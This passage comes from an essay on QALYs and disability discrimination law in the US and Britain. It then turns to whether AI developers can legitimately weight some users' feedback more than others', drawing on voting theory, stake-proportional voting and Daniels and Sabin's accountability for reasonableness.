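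Texas and HHS's *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) lists every passage the two sides wanted removed. All concern community integration, and section 84.57 is not among them. The judge granted the motion on 23 September. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, which opposed the settlement, confirms that the order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in place. But the court dismissed the states' other claims without prejudice, so the states could refile them.

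Some commenters also asked about algorithms and AI, and HHS answered that Section 504 already covers a recipient's use of them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states and hospital systems planned how to allocate scarce intensive care, and many of their algorithms excluded patients with certain disabilities. Other algorithms considered patients' long-term survival, and HHS says doing so can also discriminate. HHS worked with several states to rewrite their plans.

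The rule could therefore apply to the chatbot in the overdose example, whose developer chose tables because a blind user's lost year counted as half a QALY. The developer would be bound only if it received money from HHS, but a hospital that licensed the chatbot could also be liable, because the rule covers tools that recipients of HHS money use through contracts or licences. Section 84.57 would not forbid giving screen-reader users' votes a weight of 30 on questions about layout, because that weighting would not discount anyone's life.

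### Disability groups and drug makers

Disability organisations and drug makers both want to restrict QALYs. Disability organisations object that QALYs undervalue their members' lives, while drug makers object to a number that lets a payer say a drug costs too much. Some patient advocacy groups take money from the drug industry.

The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC) is the clearest case of a group with drug-industry funding that wants wider limits on QALYs. PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, is a member and funder. In *HHS Finalizes the Regulations on Section 504 of the Rehab Act*, PIPC complained that section 84.57 of the regulations was too narrow because it covers only life extension. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023), which drug companies also help fund, argued in a joint letter that banning only QALYs would not go far enough, since payers could switch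 to similar methods. Drug companies also support the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA).

However, the objection doesn't depend on their money. Taxpayers fund the National Council on Disability, and Harris made much the same argument in 1987. DREDF, a disability rights organisation, argued in *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that QALYs are unlawful even when an analyst reports equal-value life years beside them. DREDF says the Puffin Foundation, a charity, supported its pages on the Texas case.

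Asking what a group would put in the QALY's place is one way to separate the two interests. Families USA (2024), a consumer group that campaigns for lower drug prices and is funded largely by foundations, supported the restriction on discounting disabled people's lives. But it asked HHS to state that payers may use equal-value life years to set fair compensation for drug makers. Using equal-value life years would meet the main disability objection and still let a payer refuse a high price. A group that opposes every such measure also protects the industry's prices, whatever its reasons. Some groups have good reasons, since equal-value life years ignore how healthy the added years are.

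### QALYs from abroad, and in HHS's own accounts

A payer can also rely on QALYs without calculating any. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to press drug makers to match the lowest prices in comparable rich countries. Several of those countries use QALYs to decide what to pay, so critics of such plans, including disability groups and drug makers, argue that American prices would then reflect the lower value QALYs give to years lived with a disability.

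Suppose a drug adds one year of life at a quality weight of 0.5, and a British payer will spend £30,000 per QALY. It will pay at most £15,000 for the drug, and an American programme that copied the British price would be using a price that reflects the 0.5 weight. It is hard to say whether this would be illegal. A foreign price is not a cost-per-QALY threshold, and many things besides QALYs affect it, including how hard the buyer bargained. But HHS's warning to Medicaid agencies about using prices from published studies suggests that a quality-of-life discount doesn't become acceptable because somebody else calculated it. That warning applies to organisations that receive HHS money, however, whereas a federal pricing scheme would be HHS's own.

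The objection to the method is fair, though it also suits drug makers, because lower foreign prices would cut their American revenue however those prices were set.

American pressure has raised prices in Britain too. In December 2025 the two governments agreed that Britain would pay more for new medicines and that the United States would spare British drugs from new tariffs. NICE raised the range it normally accepts from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. A drug that adds half a QALY can therefore cost up to £17,500 more than the treatment it replaces, compared with £15,000 before. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* reports that NICE insisted the change would not let ministers intervene more broadly in its methods or decisions.

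Drug makers estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That figure leaves out the patients who lose care if the NHS pays for these drugs out of the same budget, who are much harder to count.

HHS, for its part, continues to use QALYs when it weighs the costs and benefits of its own regulations. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the current figures. HHS starts from $14.1 million for preventing one death, an estimate derived from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. It divides this by what a 40-year-old can still expect, discounted at 3% a year:

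$$\text{value of a life year} = \frac{\$14.1\text{ million}}{23.1} \approx \$611{,}000$$

$$\text{value of a QALY} = \frac{\$14.1\text{ million}}{19.5} \approx \$726{,}000$$

The second division gives slightly less than $726,000 because HHS uses unrounded figures. At a discount rate of 7%, a QALY is worth $1,205,000. A QALY is worth more than a year of life because the average person's year contains less than one QALY.

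Kearsley gives the first figure for changes in length of life and the second for changes in health. A regulation that added 100 years of life would be worth about $61 million, whether or not the people who gained those years were disabled. One that prevented illness amounting to 100 QALYs would be worth about $73 million. Much as in its 2024 rule, HHS therefore uses quality weights in its accounts to value better health, but not to reduce the value of a longer life.

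### Britain's new value set

NICE's standard analysis does reduce the value of a longer life in this way, but the British dispute of 2026 was about the quality weights from the 1993 survey, which NICE wanted to replace. Its scientific adviser Sophie Cooper explained in *Better data for better decisions* that the population, health care and public awareness of illness had all changed since 1993, and that the newer questionnaire was more sensitive.

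Under the new weights, treatments that extend life look like better value and treatments that only improve its quality look like worse value, as Biz and colleagues had found. NICE consulted on the change from 15 April to 13 May 2026 and published an assessment of who might lose from it.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) starts with the ten treatments from Biz and colleagues' sample that did not affect how long people lived, for conditions such as migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE then reviewed its 214 most recent appraisals and found 29 more such treatments, for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, asthma, hearing loss and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It conceded that the change was likely to have "a disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people and acknowledged the potential for indirect discrimination.

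It went ahead mainly because it considered the new weights more accurate and closer to what the public now values, and because it intended to apply them in the same way to every condition. It also pointed out that some disabled people would gain. Cancer counts as a disability in British equality law, and treatments for cancer, pulmonary fibrosis and lupus nephritis became better value in the sample.

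The protections for people who might lose from the change are weak because they depend on committees using their discretion. NICE promised to brief its committees on which groups the change could hurt. It also reminded them that they can accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that reduces health inequalities, and can use another questionnaire where the standard one works badly. No group got a guaranteed minimum or a different weight, and NICE admitted it couldn't identify in advance everyone who might be affected.

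On 27 August 2026, NICE published an interim methods statement adopting the new weights, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026). Under NICE's consultation proposals, the weights apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and companies whose trials used the older questionnaire must convert the answers to the new scale.

Lamb was writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug makers' trade body. The ABPI's review of 71 past appraisals also found that the effects varied by type of disease, and it warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. The ABPI asked for close monitoring and for more protections if that happened, but it did not ask NICE to give up the QALY.

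American disability groups might have welcomed part of this change, because an extra year of life in poor health now usually counts for more. British patients whose treatments improve quality of life are likely to lose, and HHS chose not to regulate the quality-of-life part of the calculation.

### Why the countries diverged

Civil rights law best explains the form of the American restrictions. HHS used the Americans with Disabilities Act against Oregon and Section 504 for its 2024 rule, and Congress wrote language about discounting the value of lives into both of its own laws. Britain's Equality Act also forbids disability discrimination and covers NICE, but it can allow a policy that indirectly disadvantages disabled people if the policy is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. NICE therefore documents the harm and gives its reasons, whereas the American rules prohibit particular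 calculations.

The NHS's budget probably matters as much. When the NHS overpays for one drug, other NHS patients go without, so NICE can present a refusal as protecting them. An American insurer that turns down a drug can't easily show that anyone else gets better care. This partly explains why HHS's $726,000 per QALY is more than ten times the top of NICE's range. HHS estimates what people would pay to protect their own health, while NICE has to consider what the NHS can afford.

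But Oregon also had a limited budget, and it named poor residents with no coverage as the people who would benefit. Its plan still ran into trouble, so a fixed budget can't be enough. Oregon lacked a system that everyone used. Most of the voters and officials who designed the list would never depend on it, while almost everyone in Britain, including the people who run NICE, may need the NHS. Oregon also needed permission from a federal department with its own duty to enforce civil rights law, and NICE has no equivalent body above it.

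Oregon's plan failed despite its hearings, survey and published list, so openness alone doesn't explain the difference either. Publishing one list of every treatment may have hurt the plan, because anybody could see that tooth caps were ranked next to treatment for ectopic pregnancy. NICE assesses most treatments separately, and its committees can depart from the standard result when that result seems unreasonable. Companies and patient groups can appeal.

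These procedures seem to keep disputes from turning into arguments over whether to use QALYs at all. For example, four independent experts shared the concerns that led NICE to reject the 2018 English value set, and people who disliked those weights could object to the survey's data and methods. In the United States, the best-known QALY calculations come from ICER, a private organisation that voters cannot remove, so opponents go to Congress instead.

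Industry lobbying is powerful in both countries but has different aims. Drug makers in Britain have one main buyer, which will use some measure of value in any case, so they gain most from a higher price per QALY or a more favourable weight. Drug makers in the United States, which has no national threshold, gain most from preventing one. This helps to explain why American drug makers joined a campaign against QALYs while British ones bargained over the price. Drug makers' interests don't explain why Oregon's plan failed. The objection that defeated it concerned how the state had valued disabled people's lives, and its list of treatments covered operations and dental work as well as drugs.

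## Who could legitimately give people unequal weight in AI training

Oregon asked its residents how to ration care, and the federal government still judged the result unfair. Somebody can also impose a fair rule without any right to do so. A developer that counts each screen-reader user's vote on layout 30 times therefore has to defend both the unequal weights and its authority to set them.

*From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on digital health ethics, uses a trial to illustrate the difference between legitimacy and correctness. We can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate if the trial was fair, even if we think the verdict was wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI, with social media as its example. People can find a service useful without accepting the company's right to set its aims.

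### One person, one vote

Voting theory has an axiom called anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Unequal weights can violate this axiom. For example, if five screen-reader users with a weight of 30 each vote for plain text and 95 sighted users with a weight of 1 each vote for tables, plain text wins by 150 to 95. If one screen-reader user swapped ballots with a sighted user, tables would win by 124 to 121.

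The moral case for anonymity is about people's standing as citizens. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that fairness is part of what makes an authority legitimate, and that fairness in politics requires an equal distribution of power. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who started from the equal intrinsic worth of all human beings. If a citizen has one vote and her neighbour has 30, she might well conclude that the state considers her less important.

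Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply voting theory to building AI systems. They doubt that the right requirement there is anonymity, which means that swapping two people's preferences must not change the result. Anonymity rules out giving more consideration to people whom a system affects more, and a developer who ignored everybody would still satisfy it.

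Equal votes can also leave the same people losing every time. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can therefore conflict with political equality.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies a remedy that doesn't require knowing anyone's stakes. It considers programs that rank options by fixed weights on their features, such as distance and local poverty for a food charity. The usual way to combine people's preferred weights is to average them. If 95% of people want one set of weights and 5% want exactly the opposite, the average ranks everything as the majority would. Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and average by angle. They prove that, in the long run, the program then agrees with each group on a share of pairwise rankings at least as large as the group's share of people, so it agrees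 with the minority in this example on at least 5% of them.

The proof assumes that options' features are spread evenly in all directions. On three real datasets, people agreed enough that every method met this standard, so the choice of method mattered only after the researchers selected data with more disagreement. For the screen-reader users, a guaranteed 5% might not include the rankings that determine whether they can read the dose of a medicine.

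### Influence in proportion to stakes

People's equal worth does not by itself justify giving them equal votes. Equal concern for people's welfare means counting a loss of 0.30 the same whoever suffers it. But a plain vote gives someone who would lose 0.30 the same weight as someone who would gain 0.01, so it can treat voters identically while ignoring most of what some of them lose.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They accept equal votes in general elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly similar. Where stakes are plainly unequal, they think equal power disrespects the people with most to lose. A stake is an effect on someone's interests, so strong feelings alone don't give anyone more votes.

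*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives a three-person example in which equal votes leave everyone worse off than they would be if every proposal passed. Each of three proposals would greatly benefit a different person and slightly harm the other two. Suppose the large gain is 5 and each small loss is 1. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one. If all three passed, each person would gain 5 − 1 − 1 = 3. With votes in proportion to stakes, each proposal passes by 5 to 2.

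Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. For a choice between options x and y, they give person i the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

Here $I_i(x)$ is how well option x serves person $i$'s interests, and f can give extra value to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of f always wins. Without that extra value, the chatbot example gives the same result as before, 1.50 for plain text and 0.95 for tables.

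Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even precise measurements of people's stakes would not replace a vote, because a weight shows how much a person has at stake but not which option she favours. A developer might know that layout matters far more to screen-reader users than to other users without knowing which layout they would choose.

A related idea, the all-affected principle, gives a person a say in a decision if and only if the decision affects her interests. Current AI training fits this principle badly, because raters often have no stake in the answers and most users have no say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey let trustees represent people who can't represent themselves, such as young children. Raters are a little like trustees, but users didn't choose them, and most users could speak for themselves.

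Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote on a decision by how much the decision affects them. They reject a proposal from the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. In the chatbot example, each user might get 100 points. If screen-reader users each put 30 on layout and sighted users each put 1, plain text would win without anyone having to measure the users' stakes. Users would also have a reason not to exaggerate, since points put on layout can't influence anything else. But a blind user who also has a serious illness would get no more points than someone with neither problem.

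One worry is that weighting votes by stakes would give rich people more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake doesn't always mean having a strong interest. A small group of poor people who could lose a site central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who could lose an investment. That seems right, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever measures the interests. A developer might be tempted to find that its largest customers had the largest stakes.

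Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, builds stakes into a rule about consent for systems with several agents, including AI systems. A decision is authorised if the people who consent hold a large enough share of everyone's stakes:

$$\frac{\text{stakes of those who consent}}{\text{stakes of everyone affected}} \ge \theta$$

If only the screen-reader users consent to plain text, their share is 1.50/2.45, or 61%, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds. The axiom itself sets θ at 1, which gives everyone affected a veto. A single sighted user with a stake of 0.01 could then block plain text, and a single screen-reader user could block tables. The developer's default would presumably continue, and Farzulla counts the person who chose it among the decision-makers.

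Farzulla admits that stakes can be incomparable, uncertain or strategically reported, and suggests checking whether the result holds under other plausible figures. If each screen-reader user's loss could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.30, the share consenting to plain text would range from 44% to 61%, so it would be unclear whether a majority consented.

### Rights and vetoes

Weighting people by their stakes can produce a terrible result even when the stakes are measured perfectly. Suppose a chatbot could amuse a million users by repeating one woman's medical secrets. Each user would gain 0.0001, and she would lose 1. Her weight would be 10,000 times that of any single user, but the users' combined weight would be 100 times hers, so the chatbot would repeat her secrets.

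Farzulla answers that rights nobody may trade away must limit the options before anyone adds up stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey try to derive rights from proportionality itself. On their view, if only one person has a stake in a matter, such as what she believes, she should have all the power over it. This works less well for the medical secrets, because the million users have a small stake in hearing them.

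Such a right is narrower than Farzulla's veto. It would protect the woman's medical records without letting her block every change to the chatbot. The limit on added risk of death in the overdose example works the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to negotiate standards that suit a system's role, such as general assistant. These agreed standards would replace much of the adding up of people's stakes. A blind user and a sighted user may never agree on whether a health chatbot should use tables, but they could probably agree that it must let everyone find the dose.

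### A health agency and a developer

Because people disagree about how to ration care, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin asked in 1997 what would make a decision acceptable even to those who think it mistaken. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes their four conditions, known together as accountability for reasonableness. The decision-maker must publish its decisions and its reasons. Fair-minded people must be able to agree that those reasons are relevant. People must be able to challenge a decision and have it revised. Voluntary or public regulation must enforce the other three conditions.

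NICE adopted this framework, but Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, found that NICE fell short on publicity. In 2020 NICE replaced its 2008 statement of principles with a shorter one. The share of the text about procedure rose from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions fell from 50% to 32%. At the time, NICE in effect allowed £50,000 per QALY for some treatments that extended life near its end, and £100,000 to £300,000 for some very rare diseases. The new document gave none of these figures, and NICE removed a draft's mention of the end-of-life rule. The document also dropped the earlier material on enforcement, although NICE's *Our principles* stresses the importance of being able to explain what informs its judgements.

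An AI developer would start much further from meeting Daniels and Sabin's conditions for legitimacy. Being a private company doesn't rule it out, since *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts that Daniels and Sabin first set out the conditions in an article about insurers. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* adds that the conditions were developed for American health maintenance organisations, which both insure patients and arrange their care.

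NICE can cite the NHS's fixed budget, which most people recognise as a relevant reason. An AI developer has a similar reason when users have to share one answer, but it also has commercial reasons that NICE lacks. Fair-minded people might accept faster service for paying customers, but they would hardly let those customers decide how a chatbot describes a medicine's risks to everyone else.

Publicity and appeal are harder to provide in AI training. When NICE rejects a drug, patients can find out and read why. A user can't see that other raters would have led to a different answer, so she has no decision to challenge. Raters are often contractors who don't know how much weight their judgements carry and who may get no more work if they complain. No regulator appears to check these weights.

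Some of this would be easy to improve. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the public can see and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. Outsiders could also test the finished model's priorities, as Park did with Llama. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing a system's answers with and without one group's stated preferences and counting how often taking part makes that group worse off.

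Developers can reply that dissatisfied users are free to leave. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving is a legitimate form of pressure in a large, anonymous market. But it gives developers little information. If five users in a hundred cancel their subscriptions, the developer may never learn that tables were the reason.

### Letting the public choose the weights

Bachmann and colleagues think people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) are more sceptical. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, they examine the claim that democratic control prevents developers from illegitimately coercing users, and they find problems with all four assumptions it depends on: that a model's built-in rules can coerce people, that the coercion would otherwise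 be unjustified, that a democratic procedure can justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent it by other means.

Their first example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. This refusal restricts the user only if she can't easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. Keeping several differently trained systems available might therefore prevent coercion without any vote.

They also describe a bootstrapping problem, which is that a democratic procedure needs rules, and people can reasonably reject those rules too. If council members had equal votes, 95 sighted members could vote down the weight of 30 for the five who use screen readers. If votes were proportional to stakes, someone would have to decide the stakes before the council met. The Pittsburgh food charity largely avoided this problem because nearly all the participants agreed that their shares should differ.

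Voting on general rules before applying them to particular cases can reduce the problem. A sighted user has almost nothing at stake in the layout of tables, but she may have a lot at stake in how the chatbot handles allergies or debt. People's stakes in a rule such as "give more weight to those at risk of injury" are therefore more alike than their stakes in any one answer. By Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reasoning, this makes equal votes on the general rule easier to defend.

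A developer can't replace that vote with a calculation. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method for drafting a model's written principles from people's reasons and values, but describes the results only as candidates. The method's scores don't measure support, because people never saw the principles being scored. Developers still have to ask whether people accept those principles.

### Four proposals

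The table gives a judgement of how far four kinds of weight could meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions if a developer seriously tried.

| Proposal | Relevant reasons | Publicity | Appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights for experts | Yes for facts, no for conflicts of interest | Yes, the test and the weights | Raters can ask for a retest | Auditors can repeat the tests |
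| Stake weights for one physical harm | Yes | Yes, the risk figures and the formula | Users can dispute the figures | Auditors can measure the risk again |
| Weights favouring disadvantaged users | Partly, since people dispute who qualifies | Yes for the rule, no for personal details | Possible, but users may have to reveal private facts | Needs sensitive data |
| One welfare score per user | No | Only the formula | Hardly workable | Needs intrusive checks |

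Expertise is the clearest reason for unequal weight when everyone wants the same thing. All users want the correct dose, so a pharmacist's judgement of whether an answer states it correctly deserves more weight. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a theorem on majority voting, which implies that many raters can replace experts only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if a wrong answer reads better and each rater's chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

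The pharmacist has no such claim to extra weight in the choice between tables and plain text, where users' interests conflict. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should influence such decisions by persuading voters. A developer could show raters the pharmacist's explanation and let them choose. *The Last Vote* (2025) instead proposes a formula for seven groups, from regulators to affected communities, in which both expertise and impact raise a group's weight. Under this formula, experts who are hardly affected by a system could have as much weight as people whose safety depends on it.

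Stake weights work best when they cover a single physical harm, such as death, because the risk is in the same unit for everyone and a developer can measure it without asking users. This addresses two of the difficulties Farzulla lists, though the estimates will still be uncertain. Each lost year of life would have to count equally, or the weights would give less weight to disabled people's survival.

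These weights would be useful only when the developer knows who is in danger but not which answer would serve them best. In the overdose example, the developer already knows that plain text causes fewer deaths, so it doesn't need a vote. Weights would help it decide how bluntly to warn people who take a risky combination of medicines. They should also apply only to answers about that danger, because taking the medicines gives no one a claim to extra influence over the chatbot's answers on other subjects.

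Weights that favour disadvantaged users have a respectable purpose but are harder to justify. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula allows them through f. Angell and Huseby object that a person's vote should reflect how much the decision affects them, whatever social justice requires elsewhere. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also aren't sure that giving poorer people more votes is a good remedy for an unequal society.

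A private company is poorly placed to settle disagreement over how to weight people's stakes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that equal weighting, weighting by population and favouring the worst-off each express a moral priority, and that high-stakes uses may need participatory or institutional justification. A public body with a mandate to reduce inequality would have a better claim than a developer to choose such weights.

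A developer could take a more modest step without that mandate. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses welfare weights to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. Suitable weights can meet the needs of particular groups where the budget allows, while giving up as little average benefit as possible. Asking a group more questions needn't give it more influence over training. The developer could collect a fifth of its comparisons from screen-reader users to learn their views accurately, then reduce those comparisons to 5% of the total weight in training.

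The last proposal is to estimate how well each user's life is going and turn that into one weight for all questions. This confuses a person's overall welfare with her stake in a particular decision. Suppose a user's stake is 0.9 in answers about medicines and 0.1 in jokes. A single weight of 0.5 would give her too little say over the medicines and five times too much over the jokes. For this reason, Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for every pair of options.

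A user who thought her weight was too low would also face the humiliation of having to prove to a company how badly her life was going. Brighouse and Fleurbaey oppose grading ordinary adults by moral competence, partly because a low public rating would harm people's interest in being recognized as equals. The same objection applies to rating how well their lives are going.

### Separate settings for different users

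Often no one has to weigh users against each other, because the chatbot can give each user the format she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and want many systems, each with its own agreed standards. But having a choice protects users only if the systems differ. If every developer hired similar raters, a user who switched chatbots would get much the same answers.

Settings fail when the person who chooses them isn't the one who bears the consequences. A sighted pharmacist might set the chatbot to use tables, then email the instructions it writes to a blind patient. The setting reflects the pharmacist's preference, even though the patient has almost all of the stake in how the instructions are formatted.

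User-chosen settings also fail when one result affects several people. If a landlord asks a chatbot to rank ten applicants for a flat, the applicants can't each have their own ranking. If the landlord chooses the setting, the landlord has all the power, even though an applicant who might otherwise be homeless has more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave people free to decide what affects only themselves, and limit that freedom where a choice harms others. A developer could likewise let users choose the layout and tone of their own answers, but set common rules for ranking tenants or sending medical instructions.
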